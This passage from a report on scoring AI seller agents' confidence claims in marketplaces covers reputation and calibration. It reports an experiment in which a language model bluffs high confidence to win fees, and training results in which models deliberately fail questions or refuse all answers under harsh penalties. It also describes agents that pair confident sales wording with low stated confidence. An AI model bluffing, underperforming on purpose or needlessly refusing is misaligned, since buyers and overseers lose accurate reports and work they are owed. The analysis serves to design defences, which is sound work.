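A platform can cancel the agent's outside stake instead of outweighing it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing whether to hold a ceremony in the town park or a private banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the ceremony moves indoors. Boutilier's compensation rule pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. He proves that every proper rule for an expert with such an interest has this form.

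For the batteries, the platform would deduct $100 for each point above the prior. A seller's agent that says 70% raises the price by $2,000 and pays a $2,000 charge. These cancel, so the number it states affects only its score, and it does best to say 70% even if L is small. Lovén and Tarkoma find the same charge for yes-or-no decisions, where the agent pays exactly what approval is worth to it. They add that when the buyer could have raised the bar for approval instead, the charge makes the agent's reports truthful but doesn't improve the buyer's decisions.

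Boutilier points out that the buyer can promise to deduct whatever the seller gains from the buyer's eventual decision without revealing its cutoff beforehand. This matters in bargaining, because a seller that knew the cutoff would know how hard it could push.

Relative to a prior of 50%, however, an agent that honestly reports 20% earns the same score as one that honestly reports 80%, because both reports are equally informative to the buyer. If a simple deduction also takes away the higher price that better packs command, the seller has no reason to refurbish them well. Boutilier's proof allows the platform to correct this by adding a fixed bonus whenever the claim proves true. The bonus rewards good packs and doesn't depend on the stated number, so it gives the agent no reason to exaggerate.

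The larger difficulty is that the platform must know the stake. If it deducts for a v of $10,000 and the real figure is $12,000, the remaining $2,000 still causes exaggeration. But even this partial knowledge of the stake greatly reduces the penalty needed. An L of only $20,000 limits the exaggeration to 5 points, and a false claim at 75% costs the agent $6,250 instead of $31,250.

Boutilier also gives limits for cases where the seller has a stake in the buyer's decision. If the platform knows the seller's benefit from each possible decision to within $1,000 and always deducts the midpoint of its range, the seller can gain at most $1,000 by misreporting. With L at $100,000, that allows a misstatement of up to 10 points. A misstatement hurts the buyer only if it changes the buyer's decision, so Boutilier suggests making the score steepest around the buyer's cutoffs, especially those where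 a wrong choice is expensive.

An agent may also refuse to speak if the deduction leaves it worse off. To ensure that an expert takes part, whatever it thinks the buyer would otherwise do, the buyer may have to pay it as much as the largest difference the decision could make to its payoff. Boutilier concludes that it is better to ask experts whose interests are small or close to the decision maker's own. A buyer with a choice should therefore pay the test lab for its opinion before trying to pay the seller to be honest.

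Finally, an AI agent has no money of its own. Lovén and Tarkoma similarly argue that an agent whose reward channel was fixed in training can't pay the charge. The platform can bill the principal, but the charge will change the agent's statements only if the principal passes it on to the agent. A developer that trains its agent on sales revenue before the charge is deducted will get an agent that still exaggerates.

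### Warranties and refunds

A warranty puts the stake into the contract. The seller collects a higher price for its confidence and refunds part of that price if the packs fail the test.

A buyer can infer a seller's confidence from its acceptance of a fixed warranty, even if the seller never states a probability. Suppose the buyer offers $2,000 more for packs with a warranty that pays $6,667 if they fail. The seller expects to gain from the warranty only if it thinks the chance of failure is below 30%, so accepting the offer indicates that it is at least 70% confident the packs won't fail. This inference holds only if the seller has little else to gain by accepting, since a seller that would otherwise make no sale might accept the warranty on much worse packs.

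However, a fixed refund gives the seller no reason to state its confidence accurately. If it owes $6,667 whether it said 70% or 95%, it will say 95% and take the higher price, so the refund has to grow with the stated confidence.

Making the agent return only the extra price when a claim proves false reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. An agent that believes the claim is 70% likely to be true expects to keep the extra money 70% of the time, so each added point of stated confidence still earns it $70 on average. With L at $100,000, the exaggeration falls from 5 points to 3.5. Without a score, the agent would state 100% confidence.

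The right refund follows from the same balancing of gains and losses that produced proper scoring rules. At a belief of 70%, one more point of stated confidence earns $100 for certain and raises the refund that the seller pays 30% of the time. To cancel the gain, the refund must grow by about $333 per point. At 90% it must grow by $1,000 per point. Adding up these increases from the buyer's prior p₀ gives a refund of

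v × ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − q)].

With the buyer's prior at 50%, the seller's agent would face this schedule:

| Stated confidence | Extra price | Refund if the packs fail | Expected gain at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $1,000 | $2,231 | +$331 |
| 70% | $2,000 | $5,108 | +$468 |
| 80% | $3,000 | $9,163 | +$251 |
| 90% | $4,000 | $16,094 | −$828 |
| 99% | $4,900 | $39,120 | −$6,836 |

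The agent does best by saying 70%, without any separate score. It puts $5,108 at risk, whereas the quadratic score alone put $31,250 at risk and still left the agent exaggerating by 5 points. The refund can be smaller because the price already rewards confidence, and the penalty only has to match that reward. Better packs also remain profitable, since a seller that honestly says 90% expects to gain $2,391.

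This is the logarithmic rule that Kramer and Rosenthal rejected for reputations, partly because its penalty has no upper limit. In a contract, the parties can cap the stated confidence at, say, 95%, which limits the refund to about $23,000. The seller would need to deposit that much or prove it can pay.

The parties also have to know v, but this is easier than under a compensation rule because they write the price schedule themselves. However, they can't tell from the contract whether the seller gets any benefit beyond the price, such as a bonus for closing the deal this month. If the seller's true gain is $110 per point and the schedule assumes $100, an agent with a 70% belief will state about 73%. A buyer can tolerate this error, but should worry more about a seller for whom one large sale matters so much that the price schedule covers only a small part of what it stands to gain.

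### Credibility without full disclosure

A seller that makes many claims can also be penalised on its overall record. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, analyse a platform that describes products in probabilities to a customer who can't see the algorithm behind the descriptions. The platform always wants a sale, but the customer wants to buy only good products and wouldn't buy without further information.

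The platform's penalty for poor calibration is the average gap between what it says and the true rate, multiplied by an intensity λ. The penalty represents damage to the platform's reputation. Guo and Shmaya checked a real example, the "hot homes" label that the property site Redfin gave to homes it said had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 such homes they tracked in Cook County, Illinois, in 2018, only 53.1% had an accepted offer in time.

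To see the effect of the cost, suppose half of a seller's battery batches meet the capacity figure, the seller knows which ones, and the buyer orders only if the chance that a batch meets the figure is at least 80%. Here λ is a multiple of the profit from one sale.

If λ is zero, the seller says "80%" about every batch. The buyer knows this, so it ignores the statement and never orders. This is the standard result for cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make.

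If λ is large, the seller's best course is to say "80%" about all its good batches and a quarter of its bad ones, and "0%" about the rest. Exactly 80% of the batches it recommends are then good, so the buyer orders all of them. The seller sells 62.5% of its batches and pays no penalty, because every statement is calibrated. Each additional bad batch it recommended would cost it 0.8λ times the profit on a sale and gain it at most the profit on one sale, so cheating doesn't pay once λ reaches 1.25.

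If λ is lower, the buyer has to turn down some recommended batches. With λ at 0.5, it orders after only 40% of recommendations, which reduces the seller's gain from recommending too many batches until the penalty is enough to deter the seller from doing so. The seller then sells a quarter of its batches instead of 62.5%. Guo and Shmaya prove more generally that the seller's best attainable profit never falls as λ rises. A seller that can't otherwise prove its honesty should therefore welcome a larger penalty, because the penalty makes buyers believe its claims.

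When products come in more than two grades, a seller with little at stake also makes statements that are further apart. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, a seller with a lot at stake tells the customer that recommended products have a 50% chance of being good, while a seller with little at stake says 60%. The further apart the two statements are, the more each improper recommendation adds to the measured miscalibration. Guo and Shmaya cite Airbnb's "superhost" label, which requires hosts to cancel less than 1% of bookings, so even a couple of cancellations look suspicious.

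The large penalty makes "80%" credible, but it doesn't make the seller reveal which recommended batches are bad, because the seller can merge them with good ones and stay calibrated, as Jain and Perchet found. Earlier models in which lying lowers the speaker's payoff led to a different conclusion because they required the speaker to name the exact state of the world, so the speaker could avoid that loss only by revealing everything. The quadratic score also discourages merging if L is large enough that the 0.64L penalty for describing a batch known to be bad as "80%" outweighs the profit on that batch.

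How the penalty grows with the gap also matters. In the examples above, it rises in proportion to the gap, so even a small exaggeration draws a noticeable penalty. Guo and Shmaya also try a smooth measure, under which a tiny gap draws almost no penalty, as under the quadratic score. The seller then exaggerates at every λ. In their example, when the truth is 50%, the seller says about 82% if λ is 1 and about 55% if λ is 10. The customer allows for this and still buys. Guo and Shmaya interpret Redfin's optimistic label as an example of this exaggeration.

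These results describe the best outcome for the seller, but even under a large penalty, the two sides can get stuck with the seller saying nothing useful and the buyer ignoring it. Guo and Shmaya show that this outcome disappears if small gaps are costly, the penalty is high, and the buyer assumes that a surprising statement comes from a seller acting sensibly. The last assumption is reasonable for a well-designed buyer's agent, though nobody has tested it on the language models that buyers would use.

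### When losing trust is the only penalty

A marketplace could rely on buyers to avoid agents that have misled them, instead of using fines, deposits and refunds. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies how well this works when a person decides whether to hand a task to an AI agent.

In each round, the user can either do the task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Before she decides, the agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports "high" or "low" to her.

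The user is unsure how honest and how able the agent is. An honest agent always reports its real chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees. A more able agent more often meets tasks it can do well. The user sees the result only if she delegates the task, just as a buyer tests only the packs it orders. After each round she updates her beliefs about both traits, and one result can move them in opposite directions.

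Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds and prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, a pattern neither side would want to depart from. Suppose the user expects every agent to report honestly. She then takes a high report to mean a good chance of success, so if the task fails, she blames bad luck and learns nothing about the agent's honesty. A strategic agent with a poor chance of success can therefore report high, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Since it would do so, the user was wrong to expect honesty. In the last round the agent no longer needs its reputation, so if only a high report wins the task, every strategic agent reports high.

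How often the agent bluffs in the first round depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. If the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure, it bluffs every time. If one failure would end her trust, it still bluffs every time when the current fee is larger than the next fee multiplied by the chance of failing. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, and does so more often the more the user trusts it. Reputation systems therefore carry a risk, because a good record can give a seller's agent more room to exaggerate.

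In this game, an agent that expects to fail also has a motive to report a low chance of success, because if the user doesn't delegate, there is no result to damage its reputation. Such a report is honest when the chance is poor, but an agent that hides a good chance gives up a fee it would probably have earned without damage. Arghal and colleagues show that hiding a good chance benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always report good chances as high, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones. Even then, strategic agents also overstate some poor chances.

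The researchers next put a language model in the agent's place and gave it the true probability of success, so any false report had to come from the incentives. They tested 100 combinations of user trust and weight on the current fee. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete.

In trusted states where the theory predicted constant bluffing, the model bluffed about 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how likely the user was to delegate. When she was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance at only 68% on average. It did respond to incentives, bluffing 12 to 16 percentage points more often once the weight on the current fee passed the predicted threshold. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that penalties described in a prompt hardly changed stated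 confidence. The difference may be that Arghal's model was told its chances and could gain by misreporting them.

The effect persisted when the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Asked directly, it reported average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, accuracy fell from 87% outside the game to 74% inside it. The model's confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the average difference in confidence between them shrank from 28.5 points to 13.9.

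Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who took the reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of the gains that an honest agent would have brought her. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss, because a bluff and a sincere high report look identical. When every agent was strategic, at least 64% of them had to be able before the trusting user did better than with no agent. These calculations come from the two-round model with a simulated user, so the 68% is not a measurement of real losses.

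The game models delegation rather than bargaining. The user pays a fixed fee, so the agent can't raise its price by sounding surer, and neither side makes a counteroffer. Nobody scores the report, fines the agent or asks for the fee back, so the experiment shows what can happen when lost trust is a marketplace's only penalty, but it doesn't test any of the remedies above.

The threshold in the experiment implies that the hard tasks succeed about 15% of the time, which allows a rough estimate of the penalty such a market would need. If the agent had to pay about 1.2 times its fee whenever a high-confidence attempt failed, bluffing on those tasks would bring no immediate gain. An honest agent would also have to pay when a task with a good chance of success failed, so the fee for successful high-confidence work would have to rise to compensate.

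## How agents hedge to escape blame, and how to limit it

If the seller's agent is 70% confident in its battery claim, saying so expresses warranted uncertainty, but saying 55% to limit the blame for a failed test is strategic hedging.

A platform that penalizes only false claims gives every agent a reason to hedge. A proper scoring rule removes that reason, but only for an agent that maximizes its average score. Some principals mind a large loss more than they value an equal gain, and they may train or instruct their agents accordingly. Others operate in markets where one bad result ends their business.

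### Risk aversion and cutoffs

When a platform scores a claim against the buyer's prior, a true claim scores 2(q − p₀) more than a false one, where q is the stated confidence and p₀ is the prior. An agent that states 70% against a prior of 50% gains 0.16 points if the claim is true and loses 0.24 if it is false, a gap of 0.4. If it repeats the prior, it scores zero either way. An agent that dislikes swings in its score therefore moves its report towards the prior. Under the plain quadratic score, such an agent moves towards 50% whatever the prior is, because a report of 50% loses 0.25 points whether the claim is true or false.

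Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) warned in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* that attitudes to risk and a tendency to overweight or underweight probabilities could each distort people's reports in this way. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) add in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* that proper scoring rules, as researchers traditionally use them, are valid only for people who maximize expected value.

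To see how large the effect can be, suppose an agent values each report at its expected score minus the variance of that score. An agent with belief p then does best to state

q = (p + kp₀)/(1 + k), where k = 4p(1 − p).

This is a weighted average of the belief and the prior. The seller's agent, with its belief of 70%, would say about 61%.

Raising the stakes makes this hedging worse. If the platform gives the capacity claim ten times the weight, the expected score grows tenfold but the variance grows a hundredfold, and the same agent reports 52% confidence. Heavy penalties meant to discourage exaggeration can therefore push a risk-averse agent to report a confidence so close to 50% that it conveys almost no information.

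A cutoff for exclusion gives even an agent that is indifferent to risk a reason to understate its confidence. Suppose the marketplace bars any agent that loses more than 0.3 points on a single claim. With a prior of 50%, a false claim stated with confidence q loses q² − 0.25 points, so the agent is safe only if it states about 74% or less. An agent that is 90% sure expects 0.16 points from an honest report and about 0.135 from saying 74%. Hedging therefore lowers its expected score by about 0.025 points but removes a 10% chance of exclusion. The agent gains from hedging if staying in the market is worth more than about 0.25 points to it, and it could expect to earn that much from two more honest claims like this one.

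| Belief | Report of the risk-averse agent | Report under the 0.3 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% |
| 70% | 61% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 90% | 79% | 74% |
| 99% | 97% | 74% |

Risk aversion most distorts claims held with middling confidence, because their outcomes are the least certain. The cutoff doesn't affect the seller's agent at 70% confidence, but it makes every agent above 74% sound equally confident, so a buyer can't tell a batch that is probably good from one that almost certainly is.

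Cutoffs can also cause exaggeration. Suppose an agent will lose its place unless its next claim earns 0.2 points. If it honestly states 70% confidence, it can earn at most 0.16. To keep its place, it has to state at least 78%, and the packs have to pass.

### When competition rewards exaggeration

Marketplaces often rank sellers and give badges to the best, which rewards an agent for beating its rivals as well as for scoring well. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled forecasters who care about both. They showed that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Well-calibrated forecasters can then look overconfident, although a decision maker who understands the contest can adjust for this.

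*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the one with the better score. One thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other thinks 90%. If both are honest, the forecaster who said 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event does happen, so she raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

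People do play contests this way. Witkowski and colleagues describe the winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Suppose 20 battery sellers each make one claim, and the highest score earns a "top seller" badge. A true claim scores 0.16 at 70% confidence and 0.2475 at 95%. A seller that honestly reports 70% can therefore win only if every seller that stated higher confidence was wrong. A marketplace that combines badges with a strict cutoff would encourage some agents to exaggerate and others to hedge, and a particular buyer would have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

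Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best for everyone. They propose a lottery instead, in which better scores bring better odds. With two contestants, the organizer can set each one's chance of winning at half of (1 + own score − rival's score), using quadratic scores that run from 0 to 1. The forecaster who believes the probability is 80% then has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says so and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. But a single event gives the better forecaster very little advantage. A second design holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. It becomes almost certain to pick the most accurate forecaster as events accumulate, provided that news about one event wouldn't change forecasts of the others. Most marketplaces would find it simpler to give the badge to every seller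 whose long-run average score is above a modest threshold.

### What hedging looks like in a negotiation

An agent can hedge without changing what it enters in the confidence field. The easiest way is to add a blanket disclaimer, such as "all figures are estimates", to every message. Because the disclaimer accompanies every claim, it doesn't help the buyer tell the agent's best claims from its worst, and a platform should ignore it when scoring.

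Vague words do more damage because they change the claim. "The packs should be in good shape" has no agreed test. "Up to 90% of rated capacity" sounds like the original claim but sets a maximum instead of a minimum, so a pack at 40% satisfies it. An agent can also describe the casings and labels in detail and leave out capacity. It may also understate its confidence to avoid an order that would lead to a test.

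The hardest form of hedging to police is a confidently worded claim with a low stated confidence. The seller's agent might write "Tested, certified and ready to ship: at least 90% capacity" and enter 55% in the confidence field. In the worst case, an agent that thinks the claim has a 5% chance of being true writes the same sentence and honestly enters 5%. When the battery packs fail, the agent gains 0.2475 points for an accurate forecast, while a buyer who read only the sentence has already paid for them.

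Experiments suggest that people can escape blame by presenting themselves confidently. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people online to guess emotions from photographs and then choose a confident or a cautious partner for a round with a $50 prize draw. Half the participants read the candidates' estimates of their own practice scores. The confident candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people, and the cautious one expected to be below average. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident one sprawled in his seat and spoke firmly, while the cautious one was hunched and timid. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

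Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with female candidates, and then with students. In the student version, the people judging manner met the candidates in person, and both candidates had average scores instead of poor ones.

| Participants | How candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident one before seeing scores | After seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 444 online, male candidates | In words | 68% | 40% |
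| | By manner | 69% | 67% |
| 311 online, female candidates | In words | 69% | 38% |
| | By manner | 71% | 66% |
| 256 students, male candidates | In words | 60% | 37% |
| | By manner | 66% | 65% |

At first, confidence helped candidates equally whether they stated it or only showed it in their manner. Once the scores were known, people turned against candidates who had stated their confidence but kept choosing those who had only looked confident. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to deniability, since nobody can say exactly what claim a person makes by speaking in a firm voice. In another experiment, with 462 people, both candidates denied ever having been confident. Participants rated the believability of the confident candidate's denial at 3.63 out of 6 if he had shown confidence through his manner, and 2.33 if he had stated it.

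A further test varied whether the candidate could plausibly deny having been confident about the task. The 536 participants analysed all watched the same silent behaviour, such as nodding while tapping answers on a tablet, but some believed the candidate was doing the emotion task and others believed he was rating products. Among those who thought he was doing the emotion task, the share choosing the confident candidate fell from 83% to 47% after the scores came out. Among those who thought he was rating products, it fell from 77% to 63%. A study of 302 students judging business advisers found a similar pattern. Support for the confident adviser fell from 83% to 45% when the students could hear which decisions he was confident about, and from 73% to 56% when they watched without sound.

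An AI agent can convey confidence through tone, layout and emphasis, though not through posture. Tenney and colleagues didn't test speakers whose words and manner disagreed, so their results don't show whether a buyer would follow the 55% or the enthusiastic sentence. The results do suggest that confidence is easier to punish when it is tied to a specific claim. A platform should put the number inside the sentence ("55% likely to hold at least 90%") and pass that version to the buyer, with the sales talk removed or clearly separated.

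### Whether language models hedge when errors are costly

In tests so far, models have responded too little to announced penalties, rather than becoming so timid that accountability would silence them. Wang and colleagues found that ten models hardly changed their answers or stated confidence as the penalty rose. They also checked whether each decision to answer fitted the model's own confidence. On the hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think made the choice that matched its stated confidence on only 12% of questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 15%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the most consistent, on 62%.

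In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same with 11 models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, a right answer would earn one point, and "I don't know" would score zero. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. Models built for extended reasoning, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better.

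Penalties that form part of training have a much stronger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with different penalties for errors:

- With no penalty, it almost never declined and got about 15% of puzzles wrong.
- With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. The model declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.
- With a penalty of 10, errors fell below 1%. Partway through training the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles, then went back to answering most of them.
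- With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything.

On competition mathematics, a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, changed more gradually. Raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from almost nothing to 34%.

Training a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt announces is harder. Mohamadi and colleagues found that such a model responded in the right direction but weakly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried a similar approach with Qwen3-14B on trivia questions and found no consistent gain, though each run used only 504 questions. They had more success leaving the model unchanged and training a separate component to decide which answers to release. This component released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5%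 of those answers were wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On a second set of questions, the component scored worse than never answering.

Training on confidence can also lead models to fail on purpose. Tan and colleagues show that a one-point bonus for each correct answer prevents this only if the calibration penalty isn't too large. If training doubles the quadratic penalty, a model with probability p of being right scores p(2p − 1) on average for an honest attempt, which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, so the model scores higher by giving up on every question it would probably miss. With the logarithmic penalty, it scores higher by giving up whenever p is below about 65%.

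Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on questions that require combining several texts, some of which they had removed. These are the shares it answered correctly:

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and quadratic penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled quadratic penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
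| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced accuracy proportionally most on the hard questions, as one would expect if the model were choosing which questions to fail. The effect varied a lot between datasets. On one mathematics set, the doubled penalty barely changed accuracy, while on another it reduced accuracy from 39–53% to almost zero.

These tests all used exam-style questions, so they apply only partly to bargaining. They suggest that a seller's agent built on an ordinary model, with the penalty described only in its prompt, is more likely to overstate its confidence than to hedge. Hedging is mainly a risk when developers train agents on their reputation scores. Under a penalty as harsh as 20, a trained seller's agent might still make some claims, because an agent that makes none sells little, but it could learn to avoid the riskiest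 subjects.

Deliberate failure applies less directly to negotiating agents, because they choose their own claims. The closest equivalent is an agent that makes an enthusiastic claim and puts an honest 5% confidence beside it, which satisfies the scoring rule but still misleads the buyer. Platforms should look for this pattern in particular, since an agent trained on both its score and its sales could learn it without anyone intending that.

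### Countermeasures and what they cost

Scoring claims against the buyer's prior already gives credit for informative statements. An agent that is 90% sure but says 60% has an expected score of 0.07 points instead of 0.16. However, the platform has to record priors, and small hedges still lower the agent's expected score only slightly.

A platform could penalize understatement more than equal overstatement and still use a proper scoring rule. Tan and colleagues built a family of such rules, and models trained on them tended to be more overconfident than models trained on the quadratic rule. Such a rule might suit claims with little money at stake, but it would be a poor choice for claims about battery capacity, where the seller already profits from exaggeration.

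Lotteries deal with risk aversion more directly. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* describes a method that pays a person a fixed prize if their prediction error is smaller than a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. Sandroni and Shmaya describe the same principle, with a proper score determining the chance of the larger reward. Because only two results are possible, anyone who prefers the larger prize wants the best chance of getting it, however cautious they are. Suppose the platform sets that chance at 1 minus the quadratic loss, and the seller's agent believes its claim is 70% likely to be true. The agent then has a 79% chance of the larger prize if it says 70%, and a 78% chance if it says 60%.

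In practice, people don't respond to these lotteries as the theory predicts. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that reports were biased towards the centre and that telling participants about the incentives made their reports less truthful. An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported error rates above 40% when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details. The researchers' later review of experiments, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

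Language models may not share this bias, but the lottery has other drawbacks. It adds luck to a system that honest sellers already find unpredictable, and few would accept losing reputation on a random draw. A fee discount would be an easier prize to defend. Training an AI agent to maximize its average score is probably better, because it gives the agent no reason to be risk-averse. If the principal's caution still affects the agent's reports, the platform can estimate the distortion by giving the agent test claims with known odds, such as the claim that a pack will pass when it is drawn from a batch in which exactly 70 of 100 do. Offerman and colleagues developed similar corrections for people. These corrections take extra work, and the platform would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's instructions changed.

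Replacing cutoffs with smooth penalties should be easier. Instead of barring an agent after one large loss, the marketplace could gradually raise its deposit or show its offers to fewer buyers as its average score falls. Any cutoff that remains should apply to the average over many claims. An honest agent that makes 50 claims at 70% confidence has about a 5% chance of an average below zero, but well under a 1% chance of one below −0.05, so a cutoff at −0.05 would rarely bar it by mistake. These changes let a liar stay in the market longer and deceive more buyers, so the marketplace should still immediately exclude agents for fabrication it can prove.

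Silence needs a different remedy because an unmade claim has no score. The platform can list the material questions for each type of goods, such as a battery's capacity, age and known faults, and require a number in reply. An agent with no evidence can repeat the prior and score zero. If an agent refuses to answer, the buyer should treat that as a bad sign. Suppose sellers' beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and only those above 50% answer. The silent sellers then have an average belief of 25%, so a seller at 40% would benefit from answering too, and fewer sellers gain from silence. This works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. Required answers also take time, can expose confidential details and may lead a model to invent a number, so the list should be short.

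Finally, buyers can pay less for hedged claims. If each percentage point of confidence is worth $100, an agent that is 90% sure but says 74% gives up about $1,600. But this pricing also encourages agents to exaggerate their confidence. Hedging about capacity already reduces sales revenue, so agents are more likely to hedge on claims that matter to the buyer but hardly affect the price, such as delivery dates. Requiring answers is most useful for those claims.

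### How over-hedging appears in the record

Suppose a seller's agent states 60% confidence in claims that prove true 85% of the time. With priors of 50%, it earns 0.06 points per claim instead of the 0.1225 it would have earned by stating 85%. Under the approximation used earlier for overconfidence, a platform needs about 20 settled claims to detect a gap this large, but would need about 142 if the claims were true 70% of the time.

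The pattern across an agent's record is better evidence of motive than the gap itself, which may only mean that the model is bad at judging what it knows. An agent avoiding the 0.3 cutoff will have many claims at 74%, most of them true, and none higher. A risk-averse agent will have its widest gaps at middle confidence levels, and the gaps will grow on claims with heavier weights. An agent that evades required questions will repeatedly give the prior as its answer, and those claims will prove true much more or less often than the prior implies.

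The platform can also give the agent the same documents in a test with nothing at stake. If it gives 60% there too, it probably needs better calibration. If it gives 85% in the test and 60% to buyers, the hedging is probably strategic, though the different wording of the two requests could explain part of the gap.

Automatic correction can make this kind of hedging safer for the agent. Once buyers learn to read its "60%" as 85%, it gets the full price for 85% confidence but loses only 0.11 points if the claim is false, instead of 0.4725. The platform should therefore show the seller the gap between the two numbers and ask its agent to restate its confidence before buyers start correcting it upwards. Until the agent does, buyers have reason to pay based on the confidence it stated.

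## Whether calibrated uncertainty keeps honest errors forgivable

In a marketplace, an honest error is forgivable if the agent that made it can keep trading on nearly the same terms. That depends partly on the scoring rule, under which the seller's agent loses only 0.24 points for a false claim at 70% confidence. The rest depends on the buyers, who each form their own view of why the packs failed the test.

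### Stated uncertainty as insurance

The case for forgiving hedged claims is that a speaker gives up some persuasive force by stating less than full confidence, and in return loses less reputation if the claim proves false.

Suppose the buyer pays $100 for each percentage point of confidence. An agent that states 70% confidence instead of 99% gets $2,900 less for the packs. If the packs pass, it earns 0.16 points instead of 0.25. If they fail, it loses 0.24 points instead of 0.73. Stating the lower confidence therefore reduces the penalty for a false claim by about 0.49 points, but the agent gives up $2,900 either way, plus 0.09 points if the claim proves true.

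Reporting 70% confidence instead of 99% reduces an agent's penalty if its claim is false but increases it if the claim is true. An agent that is 70% sure gains 0.147 points on average from the first effect and loses 0.063 from the second. An agent that is 99% sure gains only 0.005 points and loses 0.089. The two reports score equally well on average when the agent is 84.5% sure, so an agent that is surer than that does better to report 99%.

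Insured people sometimes take less care, and an agent could do the same. Suppose the seller's agent starts with the buyer's prior of 50%, and reading the seller's test file would move its estimate to either 70% or 30%, with equal chances. An agent that doesn't read the file can honestly say 50%, and it scores zero. Reading the file raises its expected score to 0.04, and a conclusive lab test before the sale would raise it to 0.25. The rule therefore rewards checking, and it also leaves the agent with part of the loss from every error, as a deductible does for a driver.

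The reward for reading the file may still be too small. If a point of score is worth $20,000, reading the file is worth $800. Suppose the buyer orders whenever it hears at least 50%, and the order is worth $4,000 to the seller. An agent that reads the file will have to report 30% half the time and lose the order, at an average loss of $2,000. Leaving the file unread is therefore more profitable, and the agent will still look well calibrated, because half of its 50% claims will prove true.

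Liars can also reduce their penalty by hedging. An agent that believes a claim has a 5% chance of being true expects to lose about 0.61 points by stating 95%, but only about 0.10 by stating 60%. Hedging also makes the lie less profitable, because it raises the price by only $1,000 above what the buyer would have paid at its prior, instead of by $4,500. People seem to respond similarly when they have more reason to avoid a blatant lie. In *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026) had participants play a communication game, some of them under an oath of honesty. The oath greatly increased truth-telling, and those who broke it avoided obvious, detectable lies and used ambiguity instead. A hedged lie does less damage than a confident one, but it is also harder to tell from an honest mistake.

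### What a buyer can infer from a false claim

Suppose 90% of agents are honest and well calibrated, and the other 10% are liars whose claims are false half the time, whatever confidence they state. Honest agents and liars are equally likely to state any given level of confidence. Of 1,000 claims made with 95% confidence, honest agents make 900, of which 45 are false, and liars make 100, of which 50 are false. Honest agents therefore make 45 of the 95 false claims, so after one false claim at this confidence, the chance that the speaker is honest falls from 90% to 47%.

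| Stated confidence | False claims by honest agents, per 1,000 claims | False claims by liars, per 1,000 claims | Chance that the speaker is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 50 | 88% |
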